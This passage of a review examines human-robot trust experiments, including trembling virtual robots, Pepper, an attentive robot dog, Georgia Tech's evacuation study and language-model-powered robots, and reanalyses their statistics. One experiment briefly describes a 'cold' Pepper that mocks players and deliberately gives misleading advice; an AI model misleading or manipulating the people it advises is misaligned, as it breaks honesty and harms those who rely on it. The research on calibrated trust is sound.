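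### A virtual robot that trembled

In *A Shaky Foundation for Trust*, van den Brule (2010) studied how movement and mistakes combine by having people play a game with a humanoid robot in virtual reality. On each of 60 trials, a card on the table between them showed the participant one of two arm gestures. Participants believed the robot saw a gesture on its own side. Both players then made their gestures. If the gestures matched, the participant was supposed to touch the card. Otherwise, the robot picked it up. When the robot made the wrong gesture, the wrong player took the card and a sad sound played, so participants learned of every mistake immediately.

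One robot got 90% of the trials right and another got 70%. Neither made mistakes in the first ten trials, so that people could come to trust them. Each robot either moved smoothly on every trial or trembled on 30% of them.

The thesis set out two models of how people might combine these cues. In the additive model, good performance and smooth movement each add to trust, so people trust a trembling robot that makes many mistakes least of all. In the consistency model, people trust a robot most when its movement matches its performance, so they would trust a robot that makes many mistakes more if it trembled.

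The analysis covers 49 of the 74 people tested, mainly because the foreign students struggled with the Dutch questionnaire. The table shows the average trust of those 49 people on a seven-point scale.

| Movement | 70% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4.29 | 5.24 |
| Trembling | 4.97 | 4.77 |

The thesis gives a trust score of 4.28 for the more accurate trembling robot, but that must be a mistake. The score is the average of 15 items, and the separate scores for the two parts of the questionnaire imply 4.77. The F of 6.04 for the interaction also looks wrong, because the reported p (below 0.005), the reported effect size and the corrected averages all fit an F of about 11.

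People trusted the more accurate robots more overall, but this difference came only from the robots that moved smoothly. Among the trembling robots, people trusted the more accurate one slightly less. At each level of accuracy, they put more trust in the robot whose movements matched its performance, as the consistency model predicts. Van den Brule concluded that a social robot should show uncertainty when it can't do a task well. The average effect of trembling was close to zero, so an experiment that ignored performance would not have revealed these differences.

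The result is less encouraging for calibration. One part of the questionnaire covers cognitive trust: reliability, technical competence and how understandable the robot is. On this part, the smooth robot that was wrong 30% of the time scored 4.51, and the one that was wrong 10% of the time scored 5.60. The trembling robots scored 5.02 and 5.01, so people trusted the less accurate one as much as the more accurate one. If trembling had helped people judge the robot, the gap should have grown, but it disappeared. They may have given the less accurate robot credit for looking unsure without thinking it was accurate. With only about 12 people per group, these comparisons are uncertain, and many of the differences between individual groups only approached significance.

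The headset also recorded how people moved. Those with higher cognitive trust tended to stand slightly further from the robot at the start of a trial but come slightly closer to it later (correlations of 0.28 with starting distance and −0.29 with minimum distance). Distance is hard to interpret as a sign of trust here, as it was with the robot that asked people to throw books away.

In *Do Robot Performance and Behavioral Style affect Human Trust?* (2014), Van den Brule and colleagues went on to test smoothness in both videos and virtual reality. According to *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), a thesis from the same university, smoothness affected how trustworthy people found the robot in the video experiments but not in immersive virtual reality.

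Time might explain the difference, if the way a robot moves matters less once people have seen how often it is right. *Human-Robot Trust* describes a test of this idea in which people and a virtual robot picked brown balls off a conveyor belt and let the other colours pass. Participants could avoid a penalty by correcting the robot's mistakes. Trust did not differ significantly between smooth and trembling robots in either a short or a long version of the task. If time were the explanation, the short version should have shown an effect, though participants may have been too busy with the balls to notice the trembling. The lack of a main effect in virtual reality also does not rule out an interaction, because the average effect of trembling was near zero in the 2010 experiment too.

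### Movements that signal doubt

Trembling helps people avoid a robot's mistakes only if the robot trembles when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a station robot gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and trembles before 30 of the 100.

| Invented example | Trembles at random | Trembles mostly before mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that follow a tremble | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Chance of a mistake after a tremble | 30% | 80% |
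| Chance of a mistake without a tremble | 30% | 9% |

A traveller who checks the departure board after every tremble makes 30 checks whether or not the trembles are informative, but catches 24 mistakes when they are and 9 when they are not. Informative trembles make the traveller's trust in each answer better calibrated, even if their overall estimate of the robot stays at 70%. A single rating at the end of an experiment would not show this improvement.

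The virtual robot trembled on 30% of trials, whether it was wrong 30% or 10% of the time. At least two-thirds of the more accurate robot's trembles therefore came when it was right, so people had reason to find them misleading. Nothing in the description of the experiment links the less accurate robot's trembles to its mistakes, and participants couldn't step in. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether trembling helps people deal with errors.

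Later work by van den Brule's group found that a robot can help people by signalling doubt through its movements before a likely failure. Here a change in manner improves calibration because the movement carries information about performance. People have to recognise the signal, though, and a trembling arm could equally suggest a worn motor.

### Pepper and the shell game

Unlike trembling, which makes a robot look worse, the cues tested in *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) were ones that designers add to make a robot more appealing. The researchers showed 155 people a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid service robot, playing a shell game. A person hid an object under one of three shells and shuffled them, and Pepper guessed where it was. It guessed correctly either three times out of four or only once, which is no better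 than luck.

In the human-like version, the researchers introduced the robot by name, and it spoke its answers, turned its head towards the shell and pointed at it. In the other version, the same robot had no name, kept still and showed its answers on its tablet. Participants then filled in two scales. One measures anticipated trust, with items such as having faith in the system's solution when unsure about a decision, and the other measures trustworthiness, with words such as "truthful" and "honest".

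| Measure | Right once in four | Right three times in four | Effect of human-like cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated trust (1–7) | 2.10 | 3.03 | not significant (p = 0.60) |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 2.70 | 3.23 | not significant (p = 0.085) |
| Perceived competence (1–7) | 2.90 | 4.18 | higher with cues (p = 0.04) |

In this experiment, performance affected anticipated trust far more than the cues did. Better guessing raised trust by about d = 0.8, while the cues made a difference of less than 0.1, with a 95% interval that excludes effects much larger than 0.4. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (2025) also identifies competence as a key influence on trust, including people's willingness to delegate new tasks to a robot.

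Christoforakos and colleagues had expected the cues to strengthen the effect of competence, but neither trust scale showed a significant interaction. The cues could still have changed that effect considerably without the experiment detecting it, because the interval for each interaction, calculated from the F values, includes effects of around one standard deviation.

The cues did affect perceived competence, which is closer to a reliability rating than "honest" or "truthful". People rated the human-like version at 3.79 and the other at 3.35, a d of about 0.3. Slightly more of the people who saw the human-like version had seen it guess well, but that accounts for only about 0.06 of the difference. So a voice, a name and some pointing may have made the robot look a little better at the game than it was. But the comparison was unplanned, so p = 0.04 is not strong evidence.

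Another unplanned analysis used people's ratings of how human-like the robot was, regardless of which version they had seen. The more human-like they found it, the less their rating of its trustworthiness depended on how competent they thought it was (p = 0.047). Each extra point of perceived competence went with 0.47 points more trustworthiness among people who gave the lowest rating for human-likeness, but the model predicts only 0.23 points for those who gave the highest. This resembles outcome B in the invented example, where gestures hide the difference between good and bad robots. However, participants gave all these ratings together, so a generally favourable impression could have influenced them all.

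In a second experiment, with 157 people, the researchers varied warmth instead of competence. A warm Pepper sympathised with a player who had lost and then gave correct advice. A cold one mocked the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when it worked. People trusted the warm robot more, and again the human-like cues did not change the effect. However, the cold robot was misleading as well as unkind, so the experiment can't show how much warmth matters when the advice is equally good.

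### A lamp that leaned towards people

Pepper's gestures only accompanied its answers, but a robot can also use movement to show people that it is paying attention to them. In *Attentiveness*, Manor, Parush and Erel (2024) tested this with a robot resembling a desk lamp, which looked at people and leaned towards them while they talked about their plans for the future. Its attentiveness raised both affective trust, the feeling of closeness, and cognitive trust, the belief that it was competent. Participants explained that a robot able to pay attention could probably handle complex tasks too. They had seen no evidence of how good it was at anything, so they had little else to base that judgment on.

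The same team then varied the lamp's performance and left attention out in *Trust Interplay* (Manor, Parush and Erel, 2025). Thirty students solved 12 reasoning puzzles beside the robot. For two groups, the robot pressed a button to answer each puzzle. It was always right for one group and wrong on eight puzzles for the other. It gave the third group no answers. After each puzzle, the screen showed whether the robot and the student had been right.

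Students had more cognitive trust in the lamp that was always right than in the one that was mostly wrong (p = 0.004). Seven of ten said they would trust the first lamp's solution to a difficult task, compared with one of ten for the second. Affective trust did not differ significantly, and almost nobody expected the lamp to support them when needed.

The researchers concluded that performance affects cognitive but not affective trust, partly because they reported an effect size of only 0.004 for affective trust. But their F statistic implies an effect size of about 0.036, and ten people per group are too few to rule out a substantial effect. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* reports that competence did influence affective trust.

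### A robot dog that failed but paid attention

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, the lamp researchers and two colleagues combined attention and performance in one experiment. Eighty students each worked with a robot dog to decode a two-word message written in symbols. Ten cubes were hidden in an outdoor area 30 metres square, and five carried symbols needed for the code. The student and the dog took turns searching for a cube, and the dog spun on the spot when it found one.

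The good dog found cubes with the right symbols, while the poor one found only one useful cube and otherwise useless ones or nothing. In the attentive version, the dog followed the student during the student's turns. It ran and hopped in a "happy dance" if the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head if the cube was useless. In the distant version, it stayed away and didn't react. The experimenter told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes. A hidden operator controlled it throughout.

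Each student then solved nine reasoning puzzles on a large board, with four possible answers to each. The dog walked to the answer it recommended, and then the student answered. The dog was right on the easy opening puzzles but wrong on five of the harder ones. Nobody told the students whether they or the dog had been right. The researchers measured reliance directly by counting how often students chose the wrong answer that the dog had recommended. Because the dog gave all four groups the same recommendations, any differences between the groups had to come from what had happened before.

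The dog's performance and attentiveness during the search interacted in their effect on how often students then followed its wrong advice (F = 4.61, p = 0.035). If the dog had performed poorly, students followed the wrong advice more often when it had been attentive than when it had been distant. They followed it about equally often in both cases if the dog had performed well. Neither performance nor attentiveness had a significant main effect.

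The interaction was much stronger for cognitive trust, measured by nine questionnaire items (F = 12.96, p below 0.001). Both main effects were significant too, with an F of 34.04 for attention and 6.76 for performance. Assuming 20 students per group, these values show how far apart the groups were, in standard deviations:

average effect of attention = √34.04 × 2 ÷ √80 ≈ 1.30

average effect of performance = √6.76 × 2 ÷ √80 ≈ 0.58

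interaction = √12.96 × 4 ÷ √80 ≈ 1.61

Attention mattered more with the poor dog, so its effect was about 2.1 there (1.30 plus half of 1.61) and about 0.5 with the good dog (1.30 minus half of 1.61). The same calculation for performance gives the rest of the table, in which the group with the poor, distant dog is set at zero.

| Cognitive trust, in standard deviations above the lowest group | Distant dog | Attentive dog |
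|---|---|---|
| Poor search performance | 0 | 2.1 |
| Good search performance | 1.4 | 1.9 |

An effect of 2.1 is very large, well above the 1.2 by which gestures lowered Mel's reliability rating. The students' interview comments fit these scores. About 70% of those with a good dog expressed high cognitive trust, as did 68% of those with the attentive poor dog, but only 30% of those with the distant poor dog.

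Attention had a smaller effect on affective trust, which averaged 3.5 out of 7 for the attentive dogs and 2.4 for the distant ones. The contrast was sharper in the interviews, where about 80% of students with an attentive dog expressed high affective trust, compared with fewer than 20% of those with a distant one. The researchers think this sense of connection made students more tolerant of the dog's mistakes.

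### Did attention make up for the mistakes?

The researchers concluded that attention can compensate for poor performance, and the statistical evidence for this is strong in the questionnaire ratings. But the difference between the attentive poor dog and the attentive good dog, though not significant, is uncertain with groups of 20. The poor dog could have scored anywhere from about 0.9 standard deviations above the good one to 0.4 below it, so the data don't show that attention exactly offset the mistakes.

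The evidence on behaviour is weaker. The interaction is about one standard deviation, with a 95% interval from almost zero to nearly two. The most important comparison, between the attentive and distant dogs that performed poorly, had a p-value of exactly 0.05. The conclusion could have changed if a few students had chosen differently, so this result needs repeating with a larger group.

On the whole, students noticed when a dog searched badly. On a nine-point scale, they gave the good dogs an average of 7.03 for competence and the poor dogs 5.5. But these averages combine the attentive and distant versions, so students with the attentive dog may still have failed to notice that it searched badly. Ratings of the poor dogs also varied much more than ratings of the good ones (standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.6), which would happen if many students thought the attentive poor dog competent and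 the distant one incompetent. The reported F of 21.65 also suggests this. The averages and standard deviations alone would give an F of about 10, and one way to get a higher value is to remove a large effect of attention from the variation first.

"Compensation" could mean that students knew the dog was bad at searching and trusted it anyway, or that its attention convinced them it was better than it was. The interviews contain signs of both. One student identified with the dog because "I also do not get it right all the time". Another took its attention as a sign of ability: "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is."

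The attentive dog danced when a student found a useful cube and shook its head at a useless one, and it was right each time. It therefore showed on every student turn that it could tell useful symbols from useless ones, even when its own searches failed. The distant dog never showed this, so the two dogs that searched poorly did not provide the same evidence of competence, and some of the extra trust in the attentive one may have been justified. Researchers could remove this problem by having the attentive dog react in the same friendly way to every cube, or by having the distant dog light a green or red lamp to show whether the cube was useful.

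The study also did not separate the other parts of the attentive behaviour. The dog followed the student, stayed close, moved more and responded to success and failure. Any of these could have raised trust, so the result is weak evidence about gestures alone. Timing and responsiveness may matter more than movement. If so, a system that only talks could have a similar effect through its replies.

The dog's operator had to know which version to perform, unlike the operator who spoke for Nexi, so small differences in how confidently the dog walked to an answer in the puzzle task could have favoured one group. Using recorded movements for the puzzles would have avoided this.

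Students got no feedback on the puzzles, so they could recognise bad advice only by working out the answer themselves, and the dog made its mistakes on the harder puzzles. Someone who ignored the dog and guessed among the four answers would still have matched its wrong choice a quarter of the time. These accidental matches should be about equally common in every group, so they don't explain the interaction, but the percentage of matching answers overstates how often students relied on the dog. If the screen had shown each result, as it did in the lamp experiment, students might have stopped following even the attentive dog after a few errors.

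A good search record also led students to follow the dog's wrong answers. Those with a good dog followed them about as often, whether or not it had paid attention to the students. Their trust was misplaced, because finding cubes is poor evidence of skill at abstract puzzles, and the dog got only four of the nine puzzles right. Students who had seen a distant dog fail were the best calibrated, but their caution was also based on the search task.

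The researchers suggest that a warehouse robot could lean towards workers, look at them and gesture cheerfully to keep their trust despite occasional errors, particularly while it is still learning. This would help if early mistakes tend to make workers give up on a robot that is better than it first seems. But a robot's work also most needs checking while it is learning, and the students who trusted the attentive dog were no better at rejecting its wrong answers. They had nothing to lose by following it, and the researchers acknowledge that real consequences might have changed the results.

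## Following a robot that has already made mistakes

Researchers at Georgia Tech staged a fire alarm to test whether people would abandon a robot guide they had just seen get lost. Nobody in the main experiment abandoned it, even though following a bad guide in a real fire, unlike in the robot dog's puzzles, could be fatal.

### A staged fire alarm

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested 26 people who did not know that the study was about emergencies. Each followed a robot controlled by a hidden researcher to a conference room, then filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The robot led 13 people straight to the room. It first led the other 13 into the wrong room and circled twice, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016).

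Once the door was shut, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot directing them to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

Robinette had expected some people, but not everyone, to trust the robot, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). Wagner, one of the researchers, points out in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered through.

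The robot's mistakes may still have had some effect. When 13 out of 13 people do something, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 100%. Bad navigation could therefore have put off as many as a quarter of people without this experiment detecting it.

Following the robot was also less reckless than it sounds. The smoke was in the corridor that participants had come through, so a back exit may have looked like the better choice. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) also points out that the robot was labelled as an emergency guide, so taking people to a conference room was not its main job. It might still have been able to find the fire exits after failing to find the room.

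Georgia Tech recruited 42 people, 16 of whom took part in small exploratory versions of the study. For some of those 16, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. Georgia Tech reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) adds that people also distrusted it if it had never worked at all.

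In the version with the most obvious error, the robot directed six people to a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still followed its directions. Robinette, Li and colleagues report that most of the six did not leave by the way they had entered, but that majority could include people who stood still instead of following the robot.

### The robot's body, its role and the emergency

The robot was brightly coloured and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. During the alarm, red LEDs lit it up and white "arms" served as pointers. Georgia Tech's description mentions no face or voice, so apart from the arms there was little to make it seem human.

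The arms were there to give directions, so their gestures carried information, as Spot's crouch did. Wagner describes earlier tests of guide robots, on screen and in person, in which a robot's motion alone did not make its instructions clear. A changing sign worked well at close range, and several arms made the instructions easy to understand.

Everyone saw the same robot, so the experiment can't show whether its form mattered. Schneier asked how it would compare with differently shaped robots, a man in a hazmat suit, or an obviously panicky student.

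There is better evidence that the robot's apparent role mattered. Several participants said the lit-up sign had made the robot seem legitimate, according to *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017). Booth and colleagues tested the effect of a role themselves by having a small wheeled robot ask passers-by to let it into a locked student dormitory. Among people on their own, 3 of 16 let the plain robot in. When it carried a box of cookies branded for an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 did. The robot's base was the same, so the difference probably came from its apparent purpose.

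The emergency may have mattered too. Georgia Tech's researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. People may also have watched the robot so closely that they overlooked the alternative. Wagner reports that participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign.

Washburn and colleagues tested this idea in a library, where people delivered packages with a robot that stopped beside an emergency exit. Participants noticed the exit in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only made sounds, but in none of 6 when it also spoke. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11, calculated from the counts) or to what the robot said, since its speech also told people where to take the package. But if attention is the explanation, a more engaging robot could increase reliance without changing how reliable people rate it.

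People also follow guide robots that have given no reason for doubt. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) describes experiments in which a smoke alarm surprised 112 people and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it.

### Two virtual mazes

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) compared trust with reliance directly in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot led them straight to the exit, while a poor one took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner far from the exit. The robot performed the same way in both mazes.

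In one experiment, participants could earn a $1 bonus for each maze, and the bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the other, they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. Apart from its first row, the table covers only people who chose the robot for the first maze. In each experiment, 30 of these people had a good robot and 60 had a poor one.

| Measure | Bonus | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot for the first maze | 85% | 70% |
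| Chose it again after good guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after poor guidance | 70% | 50% |
| Reported trusting it in the second maze, good robot | 80% | 90% |
| Reported trusting it in the second maze, poor robot | 40% | about 36% |
| Correlation between trusting and using it in the second maze | 0.42 | 0.75 |

Poor guidance lowered trust by about the same amount in both experiments, but it clearly reduced use of the robot only in the emergency. In the bonus experiment, the difference in use between the good and poor robots was not significant (p = 0.17). The way the robot failed made no clear difference in either experiment.

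The participants' comments explain much of the gap. In the bonus experiment, 20 of the 60 people with a poor robot used it again without reporting that they trusted it, 12 of them out of curiosity. In the emergency, only ten people did so, eight of them out of curiosity. Using a robot to see what it will do next is not over-trust, but an experimenter who only counted choices could not tell the two apart.

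The timing of the questions also makes the comparison imperfect. Participants chose the robot before the second maze but reported their trust afterwards, when a poor robot had failed them again, so their reported trust could be lower than it was when they chose. But the question asked whether they had trusted the robot when they made their decision, and some may have answered to justify that decision, which would raise the correlation.

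The emergency robot had a sign and two arms that waved to attract attention, while the robot in the bonus experiment was a plain wheeled model. Fewer people chose the emergency robot at the start, and many explained that they didn't want to trust a machine with their life. Because the experiments differed in both the robot's body and the stakes, they can't show what effect the arms had.

Half of the people whose robot had performed poorly stopped using it in the virtual emergency, but all 13 people followed such a robot in the smoke-filled building. Wagner suggests that simulations may not capture how such situations feel. The robot's physical presence might also have mattered, as it did when a robot asked people to put books in the bin. The mistakes also differed. In the maze, the robot had failed at finding an exit, which was what people needed it to do next.

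### Orange juice in a plant

A study of a home robot shows the clearest gap between ratings and behaviour. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people to a house, supposedly for lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so the friend's robot received them. The robot worked correctly for some participants, but for others it sometimes moved in the wrong direction and carried out a choice they had not made.

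The robot then made four odd requests. It asked participants to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave them the password to the friend's account so they could log in.

People rated the faulty robot as significantly less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not clearly affect whether they did as it asked. Washburn and colleagues report that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Sources disagree about whether people followed the requests that involved privacy. Booth and colleagues write that nobody did anything that breached digital privacy, but in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues describe participants following instructions that would have breached it.

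The experiment was too small to show that the faults had no effect. If 20 people met each version and both groups poured the juice equally often, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend nearly 30 percentage points either way. The participants also did not obey blindly in every case, since their willingness to carry out a request depended significantly on whether they could undo the result.

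As with the books in the bin, complying with an odd request is only weak evidence that people thought the robot was reliable. But someone who has just seen a robot malfunction has more reason to suspect that a strange request is another malfunction, and most people seem not to have acted on that suspicion.

### Trusting the experimenter instead

One explanation is that participants trusted the people running the study. They may have assumed that a university wouldn't let them get hurt in a fire or destroy a stranger's letters. If so, their behaviour reflected their trust in the experimenter and needn't match their ratings of the robot.

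Some of Salem and colleagues' participants reasoned this way. When asked to explain their decisions, 8 of the 40 mentioned the experiment or said they wouldn't normally behave like this. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. Twenty-six described following instructions without questioning them, and six expressed regret. Salem and colleagues didn't ask about the experiment directly, so they suspect more people had it in mind.

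The evacuation experiment is open to the same objection. Another reader of Schneier's blog suggested that the robot stood in for the authority figure who had told participants to follow it. Wagner reported that participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism. They may not have felt in danger, or they may have thought following the robot was part of the job they had agreed to do.

Washburn and colleagues add that volunteering can itself make people more compliant. They cite an experiment in which housewives who had answered a short telephone survey were about twice as likely to agree later to a two-hour visit from a survey team. People who join a robot study have also already agreed to one request. Nobody in the library study opened an emergency exit for the robot, but this is weak evidence that volunteers can refuse, because the robot only beeped, waited or nudged the door, and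 participants didn't understand that it was trying to get through.

The dormitory experiment avoids the problem, because passers-by didn't know they were in a study until afterwards. Many still helped the robot. Fifteen people or groups thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it through anyway. So people will do unwise things for a robot even with no experimenter in sight, though most individuals refused the plain robot. However, the robot had made no mistakes beforehand, and holding a door open may be a courtesy, so this experiment can't show whether people outside a laboratory ignore a robot's errors.

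The objection weakens the laboratory results as evidence about trust in robots, but the results are still relevant to robots in use. One of Salem and colleagues' participants trusted that the robot had been "programmed appropriately". A traveller might think the same about a robot at a station because a railway company put it there. That traveller could give the robot a low reliability rating after hearing it stumble over a sentence and still go to the platform it named, believing the company had checked its information.

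### Liking a faulty robot

People might also keep following a faulty robot because they like it. In *To Err is Robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had a small humanoid robot, controlled by a hidden operator, interview people and then give them LEGO building tasks. In one version, the robot made eight mistakes, half of them technical failures and half breaches of social convention, such as asking again for something it had already understood.

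Participants liked the faulty robot significantly more than the one that made no mistakes. The researchers had predicted this from the pratfall effect, in which a capable person becomes more appealing after a blunder. They had also expected people to rate the faulty robot as less intelligent and more human-like, but neither rating differed significantly. They did not measure how reliable participants thought the robot was or how much participants relied on it.

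Mirnig and colleagues describe another experiment, by Ragni and others, that did include ratings of reliability. People competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. They enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but rated the robot as less reliable and less competent.

Mistakes lower trust when people work closely with a robot. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took batteries apart with a virtual robot shown in mixed reality. Their trust fell faster than it had built up. Accurate spoken feedback from the robot preserved trust when the robot was likely to fail, but made no difference when it worked reliably.

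### Deciding whether to delegate

If liking a robot led people to rely on it, they should hand more work to a friendly one. *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* tested this online with 373 people, who used video clips to direct a small humanoid as it built a tower from four blocks. The robot either completed the tower or failed, and was either agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable version stood up, gestured, made eye contact and spoke cheerfully. The disagreeable one stayed seated, didn't gesture and complained that the work was boring.

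Afterwards, participants chose how much of a new tower they would let the robot build without guidance.

| Measure | Robot succeeded | Robot failed | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (1–6) | 4.61 | 2.96 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Affective trust (1–6) | 3.86 | 3.10 | 4.01 | 2.95 |
| Delegation (1–5) | 3.91 | 2.64 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

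People delegated more to the robot when it succeeded (d = 0.88). The agreeable manner made people feel closer to the robot, but it did not make them think it more competent or delegate more to it. After accounting for both kinds of trust, people delegated an estimated 0.3 points or so less to the agreeable robot, with a 95% interval from 0.67 less to 0.08 more.

People with more cognitive trust in the robot delegated more to it, while affective trust made almost no difference. Cognitive trust accounted for just under half of the effect of the robot's success on delegation, although the analysis can't prove that trust caused the delegation. When the robot was disagreeable, delegation averaged about 4.1 if it had succeeded and about 2.5 if it had failed. These averages contradict the paper's conclusion that people ignored a disagreeable robot's competence.

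Naderi and colleagues likewise found that repeated failures made people less willing to delegate, even after an apology. After one failure and apology, 90% of participants would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after a second. Yet average trust at the end of the two tasks differed by only about four points out of 100. People can therefore become much less willing to rely on a robot even when average trust differs little, perhaps because many were already close to giving up on it. The comparison is rough because the researchers varied the order of the tasks but reported the trust scores by task.

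The timing of an apology may matter as well. In simulated evacuations, Wagner found that a robot that had guided people badly could regain their trust with apologies and promises, but these worked much better at the moment of the emergency than straight after the mistake.

Both delegation studies measured only intentions, with nothing at stake. But people who had seen the robot fail had seen it fail at the same kind of task they were then deciding whether to give it. The same was true in the virtual emergency, where people both trusted the robot less and used it less. In the experiments where people kept complying, the robots had made mistakes at a different kind of task. The guide robot got lost on the way to a meeting room, and the home robot moved the wrong way before asking people to pour juice into a plant.

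Ratings and reliance may differ largely because a general reliability rating covers everything a person has seen a robot do, while the decision to follow it depends on how good they think it is at the current task. None of these experiments varied whether the robot's earlier mistakes came from the same task people then had to trust it with, so this explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could have some travellers at a station see a robot bump into a bench and others hear it name the wrong platform, then compare how each group rates the robot and whether they follow its directions.

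## Human-like voices, faces and manners in AI systems based on language models

Most of the robots described so far spoke lines that researchers had written. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything, needs no script. Researchers can use the same model in a robot, a loudspeaker or a text chat, changing the body while keeping the source of the answers the same, as others did with scripted smart speakers. But they have less control than with a script, because the answers are worded differently each time and are sometimes wrong.

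### Pepper in view and behind a screen

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, gave 32 people three versions of an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Participants used a text chat, spoke with the humanoid robot Pepper behind a screen, and spoke with Pepper in full view as it gestured. Including the hidden robot separates the effect of a voice from the effect of a visible body. Each participant did one kind of task with all three versions: making up a story, choosing what to pack for a trip, learning to make a drink, or haggling over a second-hand item.

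The researchers found no significant differences in how human-like, likeable or intelligent the three versions seemed, and they did not use a scale for trust or reliability. Participants were more satisfied with the text chat than with the hidden robot, probably because the text chat failed less often. Misheard speech, interruptions and nonsensical answers were most common with the hidden robot, less common with the visible one and rarest in the text chat.

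The visible Pepper performed better than the hidden one, although both used the same model and hardware. When the visible robot finished speaking, it lowered its arms and tilted its head, which showed people when to reply. People who could only hear the robot often couldn't tell when it had finished. Anyone who rated the visible Pepper as more reliable would therefore have been partly right.

In interviews, five people who had haggled with the assistant said that seeing the robot made the exchange more personal, and Kim and colleagues concluded that this made it seem more reliable. But Pepper was playing a seller who wanted the highest price, so these people were probably judging its sincerity rather than its accuracy. One participant wouldn't negotiate over a car with the text version because it seemed "too machinery and sketchy".

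Good speech also made people expect good gestures. One participant thought Pepper's movements had nothing to do with its words and found the contrast "kind of creepy". Kim and colleagues think a language model raises the standard people apply to a robot's body, though they had no robot without one for comparison.

### Botson's gestures and Misty's encouragement

In a small pilot reported in *Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026), six people solved a five-by-five crossword with two assistants that both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One was a voice-only version of ChatGPT. The other was Botson, a 3D-printed robot that made one of five preset gestures, such as a happy or a sad one, with each reply.

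Participants rated the voice-only assistant, ChatGPT, as more helpful than the robot, Botson (4.33 compared with 2.83 out of 5), although half of them found Botson more fun. When asked which assistant they trusted more to give correct or useful answers, their average response was exactly 3, the neutral midpoint. Six people are far too few to show that trust was equal, and the same average could result if three people strongly preferred each assistant. The assistants also differed in more than shape and gestures. Botson's voice was deliberately robotic, and people had to press a button before speaking to it. Participants said the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better.

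In the pilot by Heron and Lau, both versions of the robot had the same body, that of a small robot called Misty, and the recorded differences were in what they said. The responsive version encouraged people in 36% of its turns and acknowledged their feelings in 13%, while the reactive version never did either. The responsive version also used words like "we" and "let's" in 42% of its turns, compared with 5% for the reactive version. The same software also controlled the robot's face and movements, so these may have differed too.

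| Measure (0–100) | Reactive robot | Responsive robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust scale about the experience of working together | 39 | 67 | 0.004 |
| Reliability items from that scale | 40 | 65 | 0.012 |
| Trust scale about how often the robot performed well | 59 | 77 | 0.022 |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | 60 | 66 | 0.47 |

The gaps on the two full trust scales are 28 and 18 points in the paper's table, but about 26 and 15 in its text. On the reliability items, the responsive robot scored higher, with a d of about 1.2 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 2.1). Mel's gestures came with an equally large drop in reliability ratings.

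These figures leave out the five sessions, out of 29, in which the robot could not make out most of what people said. In a model that adjusts for people's earlier attitudes to robots, the responsive version led by about 15 and 13 points on the two scales without those sessions. When they are included, the lead is about 7 points on both scales, and the intervals include zero. Heron and Lau acknowledge that leaving the sessions out may have exaggerated the effect.

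Some of the extra trust may also have been deserved. The researchers judged that 84% of the responsive robot's turns contained helpful guidance, compared with 68% for the reactive one. In a puzzle that required the robot's help, 9 of 14 people found the answer with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the reactive one (p = 0.10). However, people who did better on the tasks overall tended to rate the robot as less reliable (a correlation of about −0.4), which would be surprising if they were judging it by results. The researchers tested many correlations, so this one could be due to chance.

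### A car with a name and a system that says "I"

Human-like cues can also affect trust in machines that lack a robot's face or arms. Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested this with a simulated self-driving car in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), before people talked with language models. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that General Motors supported the research with a grant, and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would trust such a vehicle.

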